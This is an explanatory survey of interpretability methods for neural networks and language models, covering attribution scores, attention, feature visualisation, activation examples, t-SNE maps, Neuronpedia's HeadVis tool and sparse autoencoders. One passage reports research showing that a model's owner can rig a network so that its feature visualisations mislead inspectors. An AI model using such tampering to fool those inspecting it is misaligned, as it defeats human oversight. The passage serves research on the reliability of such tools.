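The first serious doubts about attribution scores came from research on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained on photographs and replaced its learned weights with random ones, starting with the layers closest to the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change substantially as those weights are replaced. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when all the weights were random. Maps from plain gradients did change.

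As Adebayo and colleagues randomised more blocks of a network's layers, the signs of the integrated gradients scores soon had no relation to the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks. It remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which is still a picture of a bird. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise. Integrated gradients still traced the digits, and an analyst could easily have taken these maps for real explanations. Even an edge detector, which doesn't use a model, produced pictures similar to some of the saliency maps.

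*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of the original test depends on the task. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random one. So failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless. But the original finding that a plausible picture is weak evidence still stands, and it probably applies to text too. Readers expect to see "terrible" highlighted in a bad review, so the highlight looks plausible regardless of how the model used the word.

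Attribution methods also disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods conflict. They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on eight models and four datasets.

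The text model, an older kind of network called an LSTM, sorted news sentences by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words appeared at the same rank in both methods' lists. This measure is strict because two lists of the same words in a slightly different order can score zero. When Krishna and colleagues ignored the order, the overlap was as high as 61% for one pair of gradient methods. The results on images depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP ranked large regions of a photograph very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and another gradient method ranked single pixels with almost no agreement (a correlation of 0.001).

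Disagreement doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong, since "not bad" has two correct sets of scores. But it is a problem for people who haven't decided which question they are asking. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that the methods agree more. That would spare users the choice, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

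Some complaints about attribution come from a mismatch between what the scores measure and what the user wants to know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all give credit to variables that have no statistical relation to the outcome the model predicts. For example, a medical model might subtract a noise sensor's reading from a heart sensor's reading. The noise sensor gets a large score even though it predicts nothing by itself. That score correctly reflects what the model uses, but it would mislead a user who wants to know what is related to heart disease.

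*Signal or noise* reports that networks trained on the same electrocardiograms with different random seeds all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The networks may have learned different things, in which case their maps should differ. Even a correct map doesn't show a doctor whether a highlighted wave matters for its height, its shape or its timing.

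### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that such doubts are justified for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

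Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and decides by some rule that looks only at the attribution scores. Call the rule's worst-case chance of being right about models where the output rises its specificity, and its worst-case chance of being right about models where the output falls its sensitivity. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

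A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

The proof works because the scores depend on how the model behaves all the way from the baseline to the input, while the user is asking only about its behaviour near the input. For any behaviour near the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with both by changing the function somewhere between the input and the baseline.

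This assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces, which is true of ordinary neural networks. For a linear model, by contrast, most attribution methods give the correct answer.

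Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst case might not matter in practice if training never produces the models that cause it. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attribution scores to predict whether a network's output would rise if a feature rose, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

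Despite the theorem, the gradient is still reliable for questions about extremely small changes, and a user can also skip attribution and query the model directly. For ten features, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which changing a feature by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

None of these experiments involved a language model, and the proof is for continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. With text, people usually ask what would happen if a word were removed or replaced, rather than made slightly larger. The practical lesson also applies to language models. The way to answer a question about a changed prompt is to change the prompt and run the model. Leave-one-out does this for single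 deletions, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete.

### What language models add

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists two difficulties with using SHAP on language models: the amount of computation it needs, and deciding how to remove a feature.

A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets, and an exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for each of them. At 1,000 runs per second, a prompt of 20 tokens would take 17 minutes and a prompt of 50 tokens about 36,000 years. In practice, software samples some of the subsets or scores whole sentences instead of tokens.

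Naudot and colleagues describe another shortcut, which forms subsets only within a short window of neighbouring tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. With a window of ten, a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about a million runs. However, the scores no longer add up correctly, and two words with identical effects can get different scores because of their positions. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by looking up similar examples, because exact Shapley values take little computation for such models. The values are exact for that model, but not necessarily for the language model it stands in for.

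Removing words also produces text that nobody would write. If a researcher deletes "capital" from "What is the capital of France?", the model receives "What is the of France?" Its response may reflect how it handles typing errors more than the role of "capital". Nearly all of the $2^n$ subsets are similarly broken, so a Shapley value is largely an average over the model's outputs for such fragments. Replacing "capital" with another noun, such as "population", gives a natural sentence, but the score then depends on the researcher's choice of noun.

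The number of scores also grows with the length of the output. Each output token depends on the prompt and on the output tokens before it, so a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer give 219,900 scores, one for each pair of an output token and an earlier token.

Adding up attribution scores across a whole answer can hide the pair of input and output tokens that matters. A single "not" may reverse the meaning of a 200-token answer while making up only 0.5% of it. The prompt's influence can also be indirect. Suppose a user describes a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat, and the model writes "No" followed by a paragraph of reasons. The reasons may depend mostly on the "No", so the highest scores would go to that word rather than to the part of the description that led to it.

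Language models usually choose tokens at random from the predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Naudot and colleagues show that this breaks the guarantee about the sum of the Shapley values. Each subset of words enters the calculation several times, with plus and minus signs that should cancel, but they don't cancel if the model answers differently each time. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the guarantee, but the scores then describe only one set of random draws, and another run might give different scores.

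The most basic limitation of attribution scores is that they can't show how a model stores or retrieves what it has learned. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the best possible attribution will highlight "capital" and "France". But the fact that Paris is the capital of France is in the model's weights, and the scores cover only the words of the prompt.

The limits of attribution scores matter most when a model's answer is wrong. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) asked small models in what year Albert Einstein visited Mars, and four of the five whose results they highlight answered incorrectly. A high score for "Mars" doesn't show whether a model never learned that people haven't been to Mars, or learned it and failed to use it. Shilpika and colleagues say that their scores describe neither the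 model's knowledge nor its decision process.

### Is attention an explanation?

The weights that a transformer's attention heads assign to tokens look like ready-made attribution scores that could replace all of these calculations.

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this idea in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). According to Shilpika and colleagues, the paper showed that attention weights often correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation and how one tests it.

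An attention weight accurately measures how strongly one head draws on one position in one layer. It is a much less convincing measure of a word's importance. By the middle layers, the residual stream at the position of "bad" also contains information that earlier heads brought there from "not" and other words, so a head that attends to this position isn't necessarily using the word "bad".

An attention head multiplies each attention weight by the value at that position, so a large weight on a tiny value contributes almost nothing. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) try to correct this problem in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They also note that influence travels through the MLP layers, which attention maps leave out. A model such as Gemma 3 27B has 1,984 heads, each with its own map, so anyone who wants to display "the attention" has to pick some heads or average over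 all of them.

### Methods made for language models

Researchers have responded with attribution methods designed for models that write text. The common tests of these methods' faithfulness change the prompt again. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for instance, replaces the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. It also runs the reverse test, keeping only the highest-scoring tokens. A method and its test may therefore share a weakness, since both rely on how the model reacts to damaged input.

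*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found another fault in two popular tests. These tests keep or remove each word at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score, and compare the model's predictions before and after. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and looks good for that reason alone.

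On film reviews, random scores beat every established method in the test of whether the kept words are sufficient for the prediction. They got 0.132, while integrated gradients got 0.089. But the random scores kept about 80 words on average, and integrated gradients kept 18. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, did better than random, and it kept 62 words.

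They corrected the tests by rescaling each method's scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words, then repeated the comparison on two models with seven or eight billion parameters. Random scores now came last on sufficiency, averaging 0.427 on one model and 0.365 on the other, but no method clearly won. The best averages were 0.505 and 0.467. Raw attention from the last layer reached 0.493 and 0.461, about as good as the gradient methods.

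The differences were less consistent when the test removed the high-scoring words instead of keeping them. Grad-ELLM came first on both models, but on one of them it scored only 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random attribution scores, and several established methods did no better than random.

Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. Either way, the results don't support the usual practice of highlighting a handful of words and treating them as the reason for the output.

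Much larger gains are on record, but they need care. HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, scores the influence of token $x_i$ on a target token $x_T$ as

$$\mathrm{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\bigl(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i\bigr)$$

$M_T[i]$ is the share of the attention flow to the target that comes from the token, corrected for the size of the values. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes, which can reveal an influence where the gradient is zero. $I_i$ is the change in the predicted probabilities when the method masks the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both set to 0.5.

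On the open model Llama-3.1-70B, HETA scored 9.9 on one of the tests that Huang and Chan criticise, while the next best method scored 1.55. Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected version of the test, so some of HETA's lead could come from the number of words kept.

The HETA paper also introduces a benchmark in which each prompt joins an irrelevant story to a passage that contains the answer. It measures how much more of the total score falls on the passage than on the story. HETA's scores are never negative and add up to 1 in this test, so the difference can't exceed 1, yet the reported results run from 4.25 to 5.10. The definition or the calculation must differ from the paper's description. The labels, which the paper calls human annotations in places, came from two language models. HETA may well be an improvement, but these results don't establish by how much.

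Shilpika and colleagues have a more promising answer to the problem of unnatural text. Instead of deleting a token, their method asks how probable the model's response would be if nobody had specified that token:

$$A_\mu = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p_{\mu \to t})\,P(t \mid p_{-\mu})}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $r$ the response, and $p_{\mu \to t}$ the prompt with token $t$ at position $\mu$. The last factor is the probability of $t$ given the rest of the prompt, which the method calculates from the language model's predictions. This factor gives fluent replacements much more weight than absurd ones, which contribute almost nothing.

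In an invented example, a model gives the response "Paris" to the prompt "The capital of France is" with a probability of 0.9. If the rest of the prompt would fit 100 countries equally well, and only France leads to "Paris", the denominator is 0.009 and "France" scores $\log 100$, or about 4.6. A word that the rest of the prompt already determines scores close to zero, even if the model relies on it. Repeated information can therefore seem unimportant, as it can with leave-one-out.

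Shilpika and colleagues compared their scores with those of five other methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, using four tests of faithfulness on six models. In most cases their method was the best or close to it. The results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the comparison used only seven prompts and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. The method is also slow, because it tries every token in the vocabulary at every position. With Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, a prompt of 20 tokens would need more than five million replacements. Shilpika and colleagues expect that trying only the most probable tokens would make the method faster.

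Their best result came from debugging a single prompt, which gave a sentence about the Cassini space probe under the label "Passage" and then asked when Cassini was launched. A Llama model with about a billion parameters gave the right year but rambled about the sentence's grammar. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, meaning the response would have been more probable with other tokens in its place. One of the model's top replacements would have turned the label into something like "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence" and ran the model again, the answer was clearer. They suspect that the "Passage" format was rare in the training data, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Attribution identified the word to change, and running the new prompt showed that the change helped.

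## Why are language model internals harder to draw than those of image models?

Attribution scores rank the parts of an input, but they don't describe what any part of the network responds to. For image models, researchers could study this with feature visualisation, which produces a picture for any unit they choose. Attempts to do the same for language models have mostly produced strange strings of text. Text is harder to optimise than an image, and a reader can't take in the result at a glance. Even for image models, the pictures were less reliable than they looked.

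### How to draw a unit of an image model

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) worked with GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), a network that sorts photographs into classes.

1. Choose a unit. It can be a single neuron, an output class or a channel (one learned filter that the network applies at every position in the image).
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Run the network and calculate the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
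4. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, then go back to step 3.

Without further constraints, this gives what Olah and colleagues call an optical illusion for neural networks: an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activates the unit strongly. Researchers therefore regularise, which means favouring images that look more natural. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$ and $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural images, each step becomes

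$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\bigl[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One common penalty is on differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also blurs real edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

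A third approach uses a second network that has learned what real images look like. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates images from text, and adjusts the text until the generated image strongly activates the chosen neurons. The results can be photorealistic, but Olah and colleagues had already pointed out that, with such methods, it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the image generator.

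The method suits images because a pixel can change gradually, so every step produces another valid image, and because people can see a pattern spread over thousands of pixels without examining them one by one. The picture still needs interpretation. For one GoogLeNet unit, the basic method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several deliberately varied images, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Real photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

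### How far the pictures could be trusted

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic feature visualisations help people predict how a network will respond to an image. Participants saw reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

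Only ten people took part in this experiment, but a second one with 23 people gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than laypeople. The new photographs came from those that activated the channel most and least, so the task was easier than predicting the response to an ordinary photograph. Testing people on photographs may also have favoured photographs as references. Still, photographs are what the network processes in practice, and Borowski and colleagues had included the reference photographs only as a simple baseline.

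Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that a network's owner can fake feature visualisations. They took one unit that responded to feathers and another that responded to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the artificial images that arise during feature visualisation. The classifier switched a new unit between copying the feather unit on photographs and the doughnut unit on artificial images. The new unit's visualisation therefore showed a doughnut, although the unit did not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

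Using copies of this circuit, researchers shuffled the pictures of an entire layer, and with a small modification they could make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such tampering matters to a regulator inspecting a company's model, but researchers rarely expect the network they study to have been sabotaged.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmanipulated InceptionV1. If a synthetic "cat" image shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. It was close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third, so the network had reached a high "cat" score by a largely different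 route. The test covered one network and synthetic images for its output classes, so it doesn't show that every visualisation of a middle-layer unit is wrong.

Their mathematical argument is more general. A feature visualisation approximates the input at which a function $f$ (the unit's activation) reaches its maximum, and sometimes also the input at its minimum. Suppose a user knows both inputs exactly, along with the two activations, and applies some rule $D$ to predict the activation everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for any rule and any neural network unit, there is another possible unit $f'$ with exactly the same visualisation $\Phi$, for which

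$$\max_x \bigl|f'(x) - D(\Phi)(x)\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

A user who always guesses halfway between the maximum and the minimum does no worse. Similarly, knowing the highest and lowest points in a country reveals very little about the altitude of any particular town.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be better behaved than the functions in the proof. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them. Their proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, as pixels do, but any method that shows only the highest-activating inputs, including those used on text, has much the same weakness.

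### What goes wrong with text

A pixel can change from green to red through intermediate colours, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red", as Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* (2020). The gradient can still change a token's embedding, but the result usually isn't any token's embedding. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) optimises input vectors in this way, so it is unclear what text, if any, the resulting vectors represent.

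One way around the problem is to begin with a mixture of tokens and gradually force a choice. The input at each position is a weighted average of all the embeddings $e_t$ in the vocabulary,

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_t p_t\,e_t, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

and the gradient changes the scores $z$ instead of the embeddings. As the temperature $T$ falls, the weights concentrate on one token. (The full method, Gumbel-softmax, also adds random noise to the scores.) Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, applied it to a smaller, older kind of model and found short phrases that activated neurons more strongly than anything they found by searching a collection of text.

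Optimising an input to activate a neuron worked much less well on BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018, than on image models. Bäuerle and Wexler started from real sentences that already activated a neuron strongly. The optimised sentences quickly turned into gibberish, and often activated the neuron less than the sentences they started from.

Changing only one word was easier but still unreliable. In one run, the best choice was "hands", but its weight in the mixture had become very small early on. By the end, the only options left were the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. A mixture of tokens can activate a neuron strongly even if none of them does so alone. In another case, a neuron responded to "for" but hardly at all to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so a gradient calculated at one of those tokens would be little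 help in finding "for".

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, had more success by testing only real tokens. (They say "dreaming" because there is nothing visual about the results.) The gradient $\nabla_e f$ gives a rough estimate of what happens to the activation $f$ if one token replaces another:

$$f_{\text{new}} \approx f_{\text{old}} + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla_e f$$

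The estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The method therefore uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then runs the model on actual candidates. To discourage gibberish, it maximises

$$L_\lambda = f(t_1,\dots,t_n) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where the second term rewards text that a language model finds probable. No single value of $\lambda$ suits every neuron, so the software keeps eight prompts at once, each for a different balance between activation and fluency. In every round it shortlists 512 tokens for each position, makes 32 variants of each prompt with one token changed, and keeps the best prompt for each balance. That is 256 candidates per round and 76,800 over 300 rounds, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

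The method's most readable result is for a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. These are some of the 12-token prompts that the method produced for that neuron. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the text is. Ordinary 12-token passages average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
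| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "appellees were each individually operated - example fo ple," | 8.45 | 6.96 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |

The neuron evidently responds to phrases that introduce an example. It also responds to "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", which a search of real text might take a long time to find. At a normal level of fluency, the best prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than passages from 500 million tokens of real text.

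But this holds only for activations above about 5. Many unrelated prompts activated the neuron up to that level, so the name "the example neuron" describes only its strongest responses. The result also depended on the random starting point, and the highest activation reached in each of 60 runs ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. For another neuron, in an earlier layer, the method found words like "nodal" and "subsystem", numbered list items and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues couldn't work out what these had in common.

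They also tried to align the residual stream with random directions. When prompts did not have to be fluent, optimising them worked better than searching through 100 million tokens of real text. Among reasonably fluent prompts, the search did slightly better. So the method's main advantage seems to be finding odd inputs, which helps someone looking for attacks on a model more than someone who wants to know what a neuron does on ordinary text.

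Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, extended this method to 205 items from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Changing one token at a time often gets stuck, because a better sentence may require several changes together. They therefore had a language model rewrite promising candidates, or kept the most important tokens and had another model fill in the rest. Both versions gave a better balance of activation and fluency than the original, but Graham and colleagues still judged existing methods too clumsy for practical safety work. (Other researchers now use language-model agents that write and test the texts themselves.)

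Even a successful optimisation can reach its target in an unintended way. In one of Graham and colleagues' tasks, the method had to edit a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would be more likely to call the plan "rash" than "sound". It added a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more probable in the medical sense. An artefact of this kind often looks like noise in an image, but here a reader has to notice that the word has changed its meaning.

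A short prompt also can't show how a unit responds to distant context. Graham and colleagues distinguish local dictionary items, which activate sharply on single tokens, from global ones, such as one for French, whose activation can extend over a whole paragraph. In a long conversation, attention can bring in information from thousands of tokens earlier. A 12-token prompt is too short to show this, while a prompt of several thousand tokens would take many minutes to read, and the relevant part might not stand out.

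### Lists of the most activating texts

Researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model instead and list the passages that activate a unit most. The passages are real text, and one pass through the collection covers every unit in the model. Borowski and colleagues' result also suggests that real examples may be more informative than synthetic ones. However, the list depends on which texts the collection contains.

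Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found how much this can matter. They gave BERT sentences from several sources and looked at the ones with the highest values for what they call neuron 221. (It is one of the 768 numbers in the model's final-layer output, not a hidden unit of an MLP.)

| Source | Sentences with the highest values |
| --- | --- |
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
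| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Online novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone who had seen only the first list would have concluded that neuron 221 was about songs. The same thing happened with many other neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people lists of ten sentences without revealing whether they were a neuron's top examples or random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top examples, but in only 14% of the random lists. Across four sources of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

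Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions in the space of activations, even though there was no reason to think these directions were meaningful. A coherent list is therefore poor evidence that a unit stands for a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each source of text occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different part of the space for each source. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to resemble one another. Third, people easily see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per list and another reported 1.6.

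Not every direction is an illusion. For about 2% of the pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance. The experiment is also a limited guide to current models, because it used one old model, took a single summary position for each sentence, and examined coordinates of the final output. MLP neurons could give more consistent results, but they should also be checked on several collections and at weaker activations, which had many other causes in Thompson and colleagues' example neuron. A researcher who has formed a hypothesis from a list can write new texts to test it, including texts that should leave the unit inactive.

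### Flattening thousands of dimensions

Another kind of picture shows many activations at once, with each text or token as a dot. Dots close together are supposed to represent similar activations, but activations have thousands of dimensions, which are hard to show on a flat page.

Three points equally distant from one another form a triangle, which fits on a page. A fourth point at the same distance from all three would have to be above the page, making a pyramid. The best flat compromise is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. Any flat drawing of 1,000 equidistant points must place some pair more than 30 times as far apart as another.

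Points in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly equidistant. Gemma 3 27B's residual stream, for example, has 5,376 dimensions. If the coordinates of points in that space were independent random numbers from a bell curve, the distances between the points would typically vary by about 1%. Activations aren't random, but they can have some of the same geometry.

The simplest mapping method, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the few directions along which the points vary most and discards the others. Two points that differ only in a discarded direction land in the same place. A popular alternative, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together. For points $i$ and $j$ at distance $d_{ij}$, it first calculates

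$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and then arranges dots on the page to match these values as well as it can.

Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in this formula does not change the map, even though the data may have changed drastically. The constant multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) examine this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

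Suppose that points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters are at distance 3. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives new distances of about 31.64 and 31.76, which differ by only 0.4%. The clusters are now barely separated, yet t-SNE can draw exactly the same well-separated groups. Bergam and colleagues made such an "impostor" of a real genetic dataset, and its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

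Small changes can also produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by no more than about 1%, and got strikingly different maps. In another test, adding one point midway between two clusters destroyed their separation on the map. The method also can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, so real outliers may end up inside a cluster.

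Biologists, who use these maps heavily, disagree about whether they are worth drawing. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that distortion makes the maps counterproductive even for exploration. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the maps do not preserve distances but can still give useful information about neighbourhoods and classes. Bergam and colleagues' impostor partly supports this reply, since each point in it kept its neighbours in the same order. But Bergam and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof that any method that reduces data to a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all possible datasets. Real data are not typical of all possible datasets, so the dispute has to be settled case by case. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear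 data embeddings* presents software that displays the distortion along with the map, which seems a sensible minimum.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT experiment is a good example of how to use such a picture. They drew a map with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and saw a separate cluster for each source of text. Their conclusion rests on a linear classifier they then trained on all 768 dimensions, which could tell most of the sources apart.

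### Tools for browsing a model

Much of this material is now on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look through the parts of open models. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists tools added during 2026, including displays of circuits and attention heads. In October, Neuronpedia added a demonstration of the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read concepts from a model's intermediate layers.

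Attention heads are harder to display than neurons because a display has to show both which tokens a head attends to and what information it copies from them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced an Anthropic tool that combines several views to address this problem.

| View | What it shows | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention pattern | Which earlier tokens the head draws on in a real text | What earlier layers have stored at those positions |
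| Top tokens | The tokens with the most attention from or to them, on average | How the two tokens in a pair are related |
| PCA map | Whether the head's queries, keys or outputs form groups | All but a few directions, and whether a visible difference affects the attention |
| Feature attribution | Which items from a learned dictionary account for the attention or the output, for one pair of tokens | A rule for other texts |

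Luger and colleagues tried it on Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model. One of its heads was already known to help measure the length of a line of text. The attention patterns showed that the head also links the fragments of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The PCA maps had three separate groups. But when they tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that none of the views had revealed.

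Since June, Neuronpedia has offered HeadVis for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Its finder ranks heads by scores such as how strongly they copy repeated sequences. Induction heads are therefore easy to find, but a head whose behaviour has no score won't stand out. Neuronpedia generated all of its HeadVis data from a version of the Pile. The Pile is far more varied than a set of Quora questions, but its text predates ChatGPT, so a head that matters mainly in conversations with an assistant may look as if it does something else. Researchers can run the display on their own data, although Anthropic's *headvis* repository is a reference version that the company doesn't maintain.

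Luger and colleagues' most instructive case is an attention head that picks out the odd one out. In 98% of 185 test sentences that wrongly listed a foreign city among a country's own, the head attended most strongly from the country's name to the foreign city. The pattern was much less clear in real texts. In one, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated remark about having had a laugh.

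Feature attribution showed that the position of "a" contained information about Zambia, which an earlier head had moved there from the name of a Zambian charity. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and "Ivory Coast" was the only foreign country in it. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The attention pattern was accurate, but the word "a" itself had nothing to do with the cause.

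## What did sparse autoencoders reveal, and what did they miss?

Visualising neurons is difficult partly because a neuron may be the wrong unit to visualise. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No picture or list of examples will reduce these to one concept, so the researchers looked for better units in the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

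SAEs have revealed many recognisable concepts inside large models, including some that nobody was looking for. But they miss much of the information a model represents, and the labels given to the concepts they find can be wrong. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, simpler methods usually do at least as well.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so that their directions must overlap. Some researchers challenged it in 2026. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks can store concepts this way. One of these networks had to compress five numbers, each giving the strength of one concept, into two and then recover all five.

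When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

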